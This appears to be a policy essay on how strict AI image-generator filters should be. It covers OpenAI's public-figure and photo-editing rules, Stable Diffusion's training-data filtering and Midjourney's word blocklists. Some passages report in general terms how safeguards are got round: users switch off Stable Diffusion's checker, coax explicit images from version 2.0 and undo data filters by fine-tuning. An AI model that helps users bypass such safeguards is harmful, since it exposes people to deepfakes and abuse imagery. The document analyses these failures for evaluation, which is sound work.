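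In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each question was to draw a harmful answer from a language model, even if the model usually refused. They then used the ten riskiest questions to project the risk of the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

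They tested Anthropic's Claude models, not image generators, and they assumed that the test questions came from the same mix as the later ones. A new generator may attract kinds of misuse that no tester tried. The method also can't replace monitoring after launch, because a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could make a filter look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Start strict and loosen

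OpenAI started with strict limits on some subjects in March 2025. It described its refusal to imitate living artists as "a conservative approach" while it learned how the creative community used the tool. The basic argument for starting strict is that too much caution mostly causes delay, because a provider can lift a mistaken block later, whereas it can't take back a harmful picture.

A provider that launches with a strict filter and plans to loosen it later may never do so. A strict filter produces little evidence that it is too strict, and users who get refusals may go elsewhere or stop asking. Loosening the filter also exposes the provider to criticism that it would avoid by doing nothing. Joanne Jang of OpenAI expected people to see the company's more permissive 2025 rules as lowering its safety standards.

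A provider can avoid much of this by deciding in advance when it will review its refusals and what evidence would lead it to relax a rule. It can also let through a random sample of borderline requests on subjects where wrongly allowing an image would do little harm. D'Amour discusses a related method for loans, in which a randomized comparison of two lending rules reveals more about a proposed third rule than either would alone. Without a plan like this, a company that says it is only starting with strict filters may never relax them.

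### Start permissive and correct

Jang argued for a looser start in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, in the week that OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator. She wrote that her team would catch itself asking whether people really needed better memes when someone could use them to hurt others. She came to think the question was flawed, because it assumes that small everyday benefits need justifying against hypothetical worst cases. In her view, broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", but nobody sees the jokes, lessons and ideas they prevent.

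She also argued that employees of an AI lab shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, since after each launch they discover uses they had never imagined. A company should therefore expect to release a system and then revise its rules as feedback and real use show what works. She saw such revision as the purpose of this approach, called iterative deployment. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* on his blog, writing that earlier rules had felt like San Francisco's values being pushed on the whole world.

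The worked example supports Jang's point about invisible losses. On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model would wrongly block about 84,900 more requests, but each user would lose so little that few would complain. It would also prevent 16 misses, which would have been much more noticeable. A company that responds only to scandals will therefore tend to be too strict.

But the people who benefit from a permissive filter are often not the ones it harms. D'Amour points out that in lending, a missed default hurts the lender while a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. With an image generator, a wrong block hurts the user, and a harmful image that gets through may hurt someone who has never used the tool. Feedback after launch is likely to come mostly from users. Someone who appears in a fake nude may not know that the picture exists, let alone which generator made it, and correcting the filter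 later won't remove the picture.

The best defense of Jang is that she didn't propose leniency everywhere. She wrote that OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved minors, and she credited the more permissive policies partly to "more precise technical levers". With better filters, a company can permit more without allowing more harm. Her argument works well for offensive jokes and controversial symbols, where the harm is often slight or disputed, but much less well for sexual pictures of identifiable adults, where the harm can be as permanent as it is for minors.

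### Prevent foreseeable harm before release

Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, thinks that correction after launch comes too late for this kind of harm. Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) argues that "build first, address safety later" may be reasonable for ordinary software, where a bug merely causes inconvenience and developers can patch it. But they can't "un-create" an abusive picture that has spread too widely for takedown requests to remove. A generator can also make thousands of such pictures in minutes, so much of the damage is done before the company reacts.

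In Thorn's survey of teenagers, 1 in 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. Thorn makes Safer, a detection product that OpenAI uses to check uploaded images, so it has an interest in companies adopting such measures. The argument about irreversible harm is still sound.

Safety by design covers a model's whole life. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, divides its recommendations into development, deployment and maintenance. Examples from Safer by Thorn include removing abuse material from the training data, testing specifically for risks to children, and scanning prompts and generated images after launch. Thorn lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI among the companies that have publicly committed to the principles. The wording leaves them some discretion. Meta (2024), for example, promised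 to apply the principles "as appropriate".

One objection is that nobody can foresee every misuse, so a company that waited until it had would never release anything. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that attempts to predict a technology's effects usually leave room for surprises. They can also draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet.

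Thorn's argument doesn't depend on that much foresight, though. By 2025, any company launching a photo editor could predict that some users would try to undress pictures of their classmates. It could block those requests before launch without knowing what else people might try. This is a strong argument for strictness about known, severe and permanent harms, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a history teacher should be able to make a picture containing a swastika.

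A stricter generator also can't prevent misuse of other tools. According to Safer by Thorn, 70% of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes had downloaded the apps they used from their device's app store. Blocking a request has less benefit when the user can easily get the same picture elsewhere. This doesn't justify a large provider being lax, though, since easier access would probably bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have looked for such an app.

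### Release to a few people first

Limited release is a compromise that lets a company learn from real use with fewer opportunities for harm. Van de Poel regards the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment and lists 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. These include first exhausting other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitoring the results, expanding deliberately, protecting vulnerable people and being willing to stop.

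*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, people learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion may lock in harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can spread in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

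The model assumes that a regulator sets the cap because the company either doesn't bear all the harm or gains more than its share of the benefits. It therefore gives some reason to doubt that a company will expand slowly enough on its own, especially if a rival has already launched.

A limited release also has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If a filter fails once in 10 million requests, a trial of a million requests has only about a one-in-ten chance of revealing it. Early users may be enthusiasts or professionals who behave differently from the wider public. A trial that reveals few or no problems is therefore a better reason for a larger, monitored trial than for releasing the tool to everyone.

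A small trial also doesn't make any one intimate image less harmful. Van de Poel's conditions include informing the subjects of an experiment and allowing them to withdraw. If a tester uploads a classmate's photograph to make such an image, the classmate has been neither informed nor given a chance to withdraw. The company can protect that person only by blocking intimate images of real people from the first day of the trial. It can still experiment with looser rules on topics where it can correct its mistakes.

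## Launching strict and loosening in steps: OpenAI's image tools

OpenAI has both tightened and relaxed its rules on depicting real people since 2022. The table shows the main settings up to the GPT-4o generator.

| From | Public figures | Uploaded photographs of people |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (DALL·E 2) | Political figures blocked | Not yet blocked |
| June 2022 | All blocked | Realistic faces blocked |
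| September 2022 | All blocked | Allowed with the person's consent |
| October 2023 (DALL·E 3) | All blocked, with more checks | None, since DALL·E 3 worked from text |
| March 2025 (GPT-4o) | Adults allowed unless they opt out | Adults allowed, children blocked |

### DALL·E 2 opens in stages

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 in April 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first users were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. They could make realistic faces, but OpenAI asked them not to share those pictures while it worked on the biases DALL·E had learned from its training data.

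On May 18, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that testers had made more than 3 million images. Of the images testers downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which works out to fewer than 1.5 violations per 10,000 downloaded or shared images. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. It then started admitting up to 1,000 new users a week.

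The low rate was encouraging, but it included only violations that OpenAI noticed, among people it had mostly chosen because it trusted them. It was therefore weak evidence of how a million strangers would behave.

On June 21, OpenAI told testers by email that they could share realistic faces as long as the people were invented. Vice reported that OpenAI credited two new safeguards for the change. DALL·E now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, not just political figures, and it stopped users from uploading photographs of faces to make similar ones. These safeguards still left a gap, because a fake news photograph can mislead people without showing anyone famous. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would handle realistic faces in a documentary context.

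In July, OpenAI described both blocks in a public post. It also said it had made its filters more accurate and refined its monitoring, and that these steps gave it the confidence to invite more people. The post included only one test result. After OpenAI changed how DALL·E handled prompts such as "firefighter" that didn't specify race or gender, users were 12 times as likely to say that its images included people of diverse backgrounds. The post gave no new figures on misuse. A paid beta that summer brought in more than a million users.

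The ban on uploading faces lasted about three months. On September 19, OpenAI wrote to users that they could upload and edit photographs of people again. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* quotes the requests OpenAI cited. Users missed trying out hairstyles and outfits on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photographs, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients visualize their results. The change partly restored a feature from an earlier beta version, as The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* confirms.

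OpenAI said the change was possible because its filters had become more robust against sexual, political and violent content while raising fewer false alarms, and because it had new ways to detect misuse. Its letter gave no error rates to check these claims against. OpenAI also required users to have the consent of anyone in an uploaded photograph, but PetaPixel couldn't see how the company would enforce this. A filter that recognizes nudity can't tell whether the person in a photo agreed to have it edited.

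Later that month OpenAI dropped the waitlist. More than 1.5 million people were then making over 2 million images a day, enough to match the preview's first 3 million in a day and a half. If users had downloaded every image and the confirmed violation rate had stayed just under May's ceiling, there would have been nearly 300 known violations a day. OpenAI again credited stronger filters and what it had learned from real use, but it didn't say how often the filters failed, so the most informative figure on misuse came from the preview, the stage with the fewest users.

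### DALL·E 3 adds more checks

OpenAI kept its ban on public figures for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In a trial of an early version, fewer than 2.6% of images contained public figures, but a prompt that named nobody, such as "a famous pop-star", could still produce one, and a blocklist of names can't catch such prompts. To enforce the ban, OpenAI extended its blocklist, made ChatGPT refuse or reword more requests, and added a classifier to find public figures in finished images.

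OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 prompts that explicitly asked for public figures. It produced none, whereas the early version had produced them in 2.5% of its images. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures but asked for them less explicitly. Only about 0.7% still did, but the system refused 62.8% of the prompts. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, because the user may not have wanted a public figure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

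OpenAI added the new ban on imitating living artists in response to artists' concerns, using a blocklist of names that it would update as needed. The ban didn't cover dead artists, and the system card includes an image of a Picasso-inspired cat.

OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had misused DALL·E 2 for misinformation on a large scale over the previous year, but it expected more realistic pictures to make such misuse a bigger concern.

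### The March 2025 rules

OpenAI lifted its ban on images of public figures when it launched the GPT-4o generator on March 25, 2025. ChatGPT could now depict adult public figures from a text prompt alone. The restrictions on sexual, violent and hateful material were the same as those for edited photographs of anyone else. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. It hoped the change would help people make educational, historical, satirical and political images.

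The new rules allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings if the picture didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. A swastika could illustrate a history lesson on Nazi Germany but could not appear on a recruitment poster. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang wrote that OpenAI was still working on technical methods to tell allowed and forbidden uses apart, so it relaxed this rule before it had finished the filter.

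OpenAI also allowed edits to physical features, such as making someone heavier or changing the look of their eyes. It acknowledged that users could bully people in ways that only the victim would recognize. An image that makes a colleague look heavier could be an affectionate joke or harassment, and a filter that checks only the image can't distinguish the two. OpenAI relied partly on people reporting abuse in such cases.

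Two rules stayed strict. As with DALL·E 3, the tool refused to imitate living artists. Users also could not edit realistic photographs of children, although they could still make realistic pictures of invented children. OpenAI designed its classifier to label a photograph "child" if it showed both an adult and a child. A parent would therefore be unable to change the background of a family photograph that included children, although OpenAI had cited this as a use in September 2022.

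OpenAI published much more evidence for this launch than in 2022, including miss and over-refusal scores. But it gave separate results only for erotic, violent or hateful, and illicit content. In the 2023 system card, OpenAI reported how often DALL·E 3 depicted public figures, but the 2025 card doesn't include how often users could get forbidden images of them, even though the change to the public-figure rules was among the biggest.

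### The first weeks

Two days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that some of the new filters were too strict. He wrote that "we are refusing some generations that should be allowed" and promised to fix this as fast as possible, but didn't say which allowed requests ChatGPT was refusing. TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* quotes this from a thread in which he also announced temporary limits on how many pictures people could make. OpenAI set those limits because demand exceeded the capacity of its chips, not for safety reasons.

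Requests for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, may have been among them. OpenAI allowed the styles of studios but not of living artists. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT still sometimes refused Ghibli requests, citing copyright.

The exception for studios also made the rule on artists look arbitrary. In PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, says that the company's policies prevent images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, is alive, but a user could get something close to his style by naming the studio. Because the rule depended on the name in the prompt, it was easy to enforce but gave Miyazaki little protection.

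Reports from those first days are hard to interpret because OpenAI released the new generator gradually. Some users still had DALL·E 3, with its older and stricter rules, and ChatGPT didn't show which generator had made a picture. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison described significant confusion, and OpenAI later labeled the DALL·E images. A user who couldn't get a picture of a politician in late March might have received an over-refusal from the new system or a correct refusal from the old one.

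### From GPT-4o to Images 2.5

By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required users to get a real person's explicit consent before editing a picture of that person. Public figures could still opt out of being depicted by ChatGPT from a text prompt. In October, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited some uses of a person's likeness without their consent, including realistic images and voices.

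That month the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image generators to show each of fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology leaders, at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Grok, xAI's chatbot, allowed all fifteen and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. OpenAI's published rules didn't forbid showing an adult public figure at a protest. The people ChatGPT refused to show may have opted out, or it may have refused those requests by mistake, and the test doesn't show which.

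A more capable image generator can need a stricter filter even if nobody has misused the old one. The most clearly documented new restriction of 2026, on biology, is an example. In 2023, testers had seen little danger in DALL·E 3's scientific diagrams, partly because they were inaccurate. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert judged a few pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy specifically for images and applied it to everything users submitted and the generator produced. Images 2.5 didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, but the company kept the policy as a precaution.

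Greater realism posed a similar problem for pictures of people. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 could make more convincing deepfakes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that the new model is better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs, which helps people retouch wedding pictures but also fake compromising ones. For Images 2.5, OpenAI described a check that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. A prompt such as "Add a cigarette" can be harmless on its own but inappropriate when the photograph shows a twelve-year-old.

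OpenAI also changed what it counts as a failure. In its 2026 tests, OpenAI put less weight on whether a picture fits a forbidden category and more on whether the picture could do real harm. Some pictures that would have counted as failures in 2025 may therefore no longer count, even if the filter and written rules haven't changed.

The rules on satire are less clear than in 2025, when OpenAI gave satire as a reason to allow images of public figures. The Images 2.5 system card lists religious figures and religious satire among the categories its safeguards should protect against, without specifying which kinds are forbidden. Neither 2026 card mentions the opt-out for public figures or states whether users can now edit photographs of children, which OpenAI had promised to reconsider. By September 2026, people were making over 200 times as many pictures a week with OpenAI's tools as when it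 dropped the waitlist in 2022.

### Should public figures have to opt out?

To opt out, people have to know that ChatGPT can depict them, then find and fill in OpenAI's form. Until they do, anyone can make pictures of them, as long as the pictures follow OpenAI's other rules. On launch day, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. Two weeks later, Kieran Lindsay of the University of Technology Sydney (2025) described a flood of pictures of public figures. He wrote that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. BGR objected more broadly that OpenAI had made deepfakes too easy.

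In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang defended this approach by arguing that the rules should apply equally to everyone. She wrote that OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough", so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves whether to allow it.

That is a good argument against OpenAI drawing up a list of protected celebrities, but it doesn't favor an opt-out over an opt-in. An opt-in would also let people decide for themselves, without OpenAI judging anyone's importance. The two differ only in how they treat people who have said nothing, which is what the critics are complaining about.

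OpenAI's stronger argument concerns satire and political speech. Few politicians would agree to be mocked, so an opt-in would stop most users from making cartoons of them. However, an opt-out protects satire only until its targets object, since a president who dislikes the cartoons can also fill in the opt-out form.

On paper, the rules also give famous people less protection than others. Suppose the drama teacher now wants a satirical poster with a politician as Macbeth. If she chooses the prime minister, whose face the generator can reproduce, she can type the name and get a picture unless the prime minister has opted out. If she chooses the mayor of her town, she will probably have to upload a photograph, and OpenAI's 2025 policy then requires the mayor's explicit consent. One argument for this difference is that people have more reason to depict a prime minister, but that is not Jang's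 argument. In practice the mayor may not be much better off, since OpenAI has no obvious way to check that the teacher asked for consent.

OpenAI chose an opt-in rule for people's likenesses in its Sora video app. After complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, it said that famous people and their relatives "should ultimately have control" of such portrayals, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports. When Columbia Journalism Review asked why ChatGPT's rules were different, OpenAI pointed to the dangers of "hyperrealistic video and audio". OpenAI's own warnings about Images 2.0 and 2.5 make this distinction between video and images less convincing than it was in 2025. Fake speech makes a video more persuasive than a still picture, but a realistic photograph of a politician at a protest they never attended can also mislead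 people.

The opt-out is easiest to defend for heads of government and film stars, who have staff to handle such forms and whom people often have good reason to depict. It is much harder to defend for a retired athlete or someone briefly in the news years ago. OpenAI could take on some of the work, for example by writing to candidates before an election. It doesn't report in its system cards how many people have opted out or how quickly a request takes effect, so outsiders can't tell whether most public figures don't mind being depicted or have never heard of the form.

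## Setting strictness in a model anyone can download: Stable Diffusion

OpenAI can change ChatGPT's filters for everyone because its own computers make the pictures. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave up that control in August 2022 when it published the model's files. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. A developer can include a filter with such a model, but users can remove it, and the developer can't recall files already on other people's computers. It can only change how strict the next version is, or add filters to a service it runs itself.

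### A filter that users could switch off

The first public version came with a classifier that checked finished pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described its purpose as removing pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", and noted that users could readily adjust its settings. The license made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. A checker like this helps people avoid seeing pornography by accident, but it doesn't protect a woman whose ex-boyfriend wants to make a fake nude of her, because he can turn it off.

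According to the trade publication ActuIA, Stable Diffusion leaked before its public release, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it.

The checker also had a high false positive rate, which *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) cited as a reason for not using it in research on inappropriate images. False alarms do more damage to an optional filter than to a compulsory one, because a Stable Diffusion user can respond by switching the filter off, while a ChatGPT user cannot.

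Stability AI could be stricter in its paid online service than in the free download. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* reports that the service had content filters, while people could use the downloaded model without restrictions.

### Moving the limit into the training data

For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI trained a new model on pictures it had filtered to remove sexual content. Users can't switch off this kind of filter, because the developer applies it to the training pictures before the model is made.

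Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery, not to censor nudity as such. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW ("not safe for work") usually means sexual material. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, which is how they draw an astronaut on a horse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that removing abuse images from the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them. Stability AI had to remove one or the other, and it chose the sexual content.

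### What cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.98 mean

Stability AI took its training pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images. LAION, the organization that compiled it, also supplied a classifier that estimates how likely each picture is to be unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1, above which the filter discarded a picture. For part of the training of version 2.1, released on December 7, Stability AI raised the cut-off to 0.98.

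The table shows what each value would do to five pictures with hypothetical scores.

| Picture | Estimated chance of being unsafe | Cut-off of 0.1 | Cut-off of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine valley | 0.01 | Kept | Kept |
| Bare-chested actor playing Macbeth | 0.20 | Discarded | Kept |
| Swimmers on a beach | 0.40 | Discarded | Kept |
| Explicit photograph in poor light | 0.90 | Discarded | Kept |
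| Explicit photograph in good light | 0.99 | Discarded | Discarded |

If the estimates are accurate, 800 of every 1,000 pictures with a score of 0.20 are harmless, and 900 of every 1,000 with a score of 0.90 are unsafe. The stricter filter discards all the pictures that score 0.20, and the looser filter keeps all those that score 0.90.

Under Elkan's rule for weighing the two mistakes, a cut-off of 0.1 makes sense if keeping an unsafe picture is 9 times as bad as losing a harmless one, while a cut-off of 0.98 makes sense if losing a harmless picture is 49 times as bad as keeping an unsafe one. Stability AI is unlikely to have changed its mind that much in a few weeks. The classifier's scores may not have been true probabilities. If the classifier gave nearly all explicit pictures a score above 0.98, the looser filter would still have removed most of them.

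Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new, looser filter "still stripped out adult content" but produced fewer false positives. The announcement doesn't give figures for how many pictures the old or new setting removed, or how many explicit ones the new setting let in.

According to the same announcement, the first filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better than its predecessor at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. This is probably because an ordinary photograph of a person may resemble pornography in bare skin or pose, while a landscape does not. Most of the doubtful scores would then go to pictures of people, and a cut-off of 0.1 discards nearly every doubtful case.

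Stability AI made version 2.1 by fine-tuning the finished 2.0 model, that is, training it further, with the looser filter. A copy of the 2.1 model card on Hugging Face lists the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly using a batch of pictures. The smaller of the two main models had already trained for 1.4 million steps at the strict 0.1 cut-off, and Stability AI added 220,000 at the looser 0.98, about 14% of the new total. The larger one got 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. Version 2.1 therefore learned mostly from the strictly filtered data, and its training included pictures of swimmers only at a late stage.

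The loosening is easy to overlook because, in Microsoft's copy of the 2.1 card, it appears only in the list of training steps. The paragraph on training data still lists a "conservative" cut-off of 0.1.

### The complaints about version 2.0

Fortune (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made it harder to produce sexual images and pictures of celebrities, and that it no longer imitated named artists such as Greg Rutkowski, a game illustrator whose name had been popular in prompts. Many users assumed that Stability AI had removed all of this material on purpose. One person quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the model couldn't be as good as earlier ones with most of the high-quality images gone from its training data.

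Only the loss of sexual images was a direct result of the filter. Mostaque attributed the other changes to a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data with many celebrities and artists, and the new encoder's training data had far fewer. Complaints about version 2.0 are therefore a poor measure of how much the filter worsened the model. The improvement in version 2.1 doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, since Stability AI credited it to more data and more training as well as looser filtering. The company's admission about missing people is better evidence because it concerns the data directly.

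Others objected on principle. Unstable Diffusion, a community project for making sexual images, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody limits what artists can draw with a brush, so new tools shouldn't have limits either. The comparison leaves out that almost anyone can generate a convincing nude of a classmate by typing a sentence, while few people have the skill to paint one.

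Mostaque told his critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, and that none of them had explained why it would make sense to publish a model that included both those images and children. The first answer weakens the second, because if users can easily put the sexual content back, the dangerous combination is missing only until someone does. His remaining argument is that Stability AI wouldn't be supplying the combination itself, and that each user would have to take a deliberate extra step or find someone who had.

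Like OpenAI with DALL·E 2, he reasoned that adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. But OpenAI could decide what to add back to DALL·E 2, while anyone could add to Stable Diffusion.

### Whether the limit lasted

Version 2.0 could make explicit images even without fine-tuning. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, one participant had thought the new version was inherently safe, but another tested it and found it "trivial" to produce sexual content. He also found that the software didn't include an image checker for 2.0 by default, so he added the one from version 1.5 for his Twitter bot. One user's test proves little about how often this happened, but Creţu and colleagues cite later research that also got sexually explicit images from the 2.x models.

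People who disliked the new version could also keep the old one. Three years after the release of 2.0, Creţu and colleagues still described the 1.x design as popular for making child abuse images. The original download page for version 1.5 has since been deleted, but when a user named aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* asked for help, another user pointed to a page with the same content. In *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users reported in November 2025 that the official page for version 2.1 had disappeared too, but other people had already made copies.

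Creţu and colleagues tested Mostaque's other option, removing images of children from the training data. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a collection of billions of images. They then trained models on filtered data and checked whether the models could still combine a child with something else. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

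Filtering made these pictures harder to get, though it was still not difficult. The children in them also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning could undo the protection, even when the filter had removed every picture of a child from the training data. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering out children offer limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones.

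The researchers trained their models on much smaller datasets than Stable Diffusion's, and a child wearing glasses may be easier to produce than the images the filter is meant to prevent. They also didn't test a filter for sexual content. But they chose to filter children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", so there is little reason to think Stability AI's filter was more reliable.

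Removing children from the training data also affected ordinary pictures. The filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". Stability AI had filtered out something quite different, and it also lost harmless pictures of people. Filtering a whole subject out of the training data tends to affect related subjects too.

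A more drastic filter can work better, at least against people who only type prompts. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed every picture of a person they could find and then couldn't get it to draw anyone, whether the request was harmful or not. Such a model would be useless for the drama teacher's poster and for most of what people want from an image generator.

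The data filter in version 2.0 hindered casual users, but Stability AI loosened it within weeks, and users had ways around it from the start. Yet it immediately made ordinary pictures of people worse for everyone who used the new version. Data filtering is easier to justify in a closed model, where the provider can also check prompts and finished pictures, and users can't retrain the model unless the provider lets them.

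### Later rules

Stability AI continued to filter its training data. In *Stable Safety*, the company promises such filters for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone, and filters on prompts and finished pictures for the services it hosts. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, it says it also tests models before release and fine-tunes them to remove harmful abilities. It says it tested all its models for problems related to child abuse imagery and found none.

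The company also sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, and received no user reports of this kind of violation. These low numbers are weak evidence about the downloaded models, because Stability AI can examine prompts and uploads on its own service but not on other people's computers. It also attaches a record of origin to pictures made through its service but hasn't done so for pictures from its openly released models, which makes them harder to trace.

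Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on July 31, prohibits using its technology for content relating to sexual acts, even if everyone depicted is a fictional adult. The policy also covers people who run the models on their own computers under three of the company's licenses. It doesn't mention the OpenRAIL licenses that came with versions 1.4 and 2.0, so it's unclear whether it applies to those models. The penalty it describes is loss of access to Stability AI's products and services, which would have little effect on someone who has already downloaded a model.

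The policy had more effect on companies that run the models for other people. Civitai, a website where people share image models and make pictures with them, withdrew Stability AI's core models from its online generator on July 30, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). People could no longer use these models to make sexual pictures on Civitai's website, though they could still do so by running the models at home.

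## Blocking words after each incident: Midjourney and Microsoft

Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July 2022. Because it runs the generator as a service, it can change the filter for every user at once, which Stability AI cannot do. In its first two years, Midjourney usually responded to an incident by adding a word or a name to a blocklist. Microsoft did the same in March 2024, when one of its engineers publicly complained about its image tool. Blocklists are quick to change, but they also stop people who mean no harm, and users who intend harm can often find another word.

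### How trouble reaches a provider

Midjourney's users made their pictures on the chat service Discord, where other subscribers could by default see both the prompts and the results. Founder and chief executive David Holz said in late 2022 that moderators tracked this output and responded to users' complaints (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, searched the public feed and found that users were already making fake news photographs of American politicians.

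Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, an independent researcher who had shown that version 6 sometimes drew naked women when he asked only for photographs of a beach party. A blocklist could not have caught those prompts, because they contained no objectionable words. Banning people who report faults also gives others a reason to go to a newspaper before telling the company.

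Once a company knows about a problem, it can repair the generator or restrict the prompts. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, compared these options in The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023). He was discussing sexist bias, but his reasoning applies to most faults in generated images. Filtering the training data, before or during training, is slow and expensive, so companies choose the cheapest and quickest option and "lock down the prompts", which in his view produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Midjourney, which listed only 11 employees in March 2024, had more reason than most companies to choose that option.

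### China's president and the placenta

In 2022, Midjourney blocked the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, in one of its earliest known name blocks. Holz said at the time that "we just want to minimize drama". He wrote that political satire was unacceptable in China and could endanger people who used the service there, and that their access mattered more than other users' ability to make satire. According to Fox News, he also said that Midjourney blocked Xi's name only after users abused the tool.

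According to *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, the block became widely known in March 2023 through a Washington Post report by Stanley-Becker and Harwell. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes a test in which journalists asked for a portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When they used the same prompt with "President Xi", they got a warning that the phrase was banned. Users complained that they could mock every leader except an authoritarian one.

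Holz called the cost-benefit analysis "clear", arguing that satire by "random people" added very little. That undervalues political satire, and the block also stopped non-satirical prompts containing the phrase. Midjourney could have blocked the phrase only for users in China, but this wouldn't have helped if Holz feared that satire made elsewhere would cause trouble for those users.

Midjourney also blocked medical words. In early 2023, Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, tried to make a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney blocked her prompt. She found more banned words and took them to MIT Technology Review. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) lists "fallopian tubes", "uterine", "cervix" and "sperm" among them, while "liver" and "kidney" were allowed. Some people who tried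 the banned words were temporarily locked out. The Intercept's reporter later found that Midjourney also blocked "abortion", "condom" and "speculum", but generated an image of an antique stethoscope.

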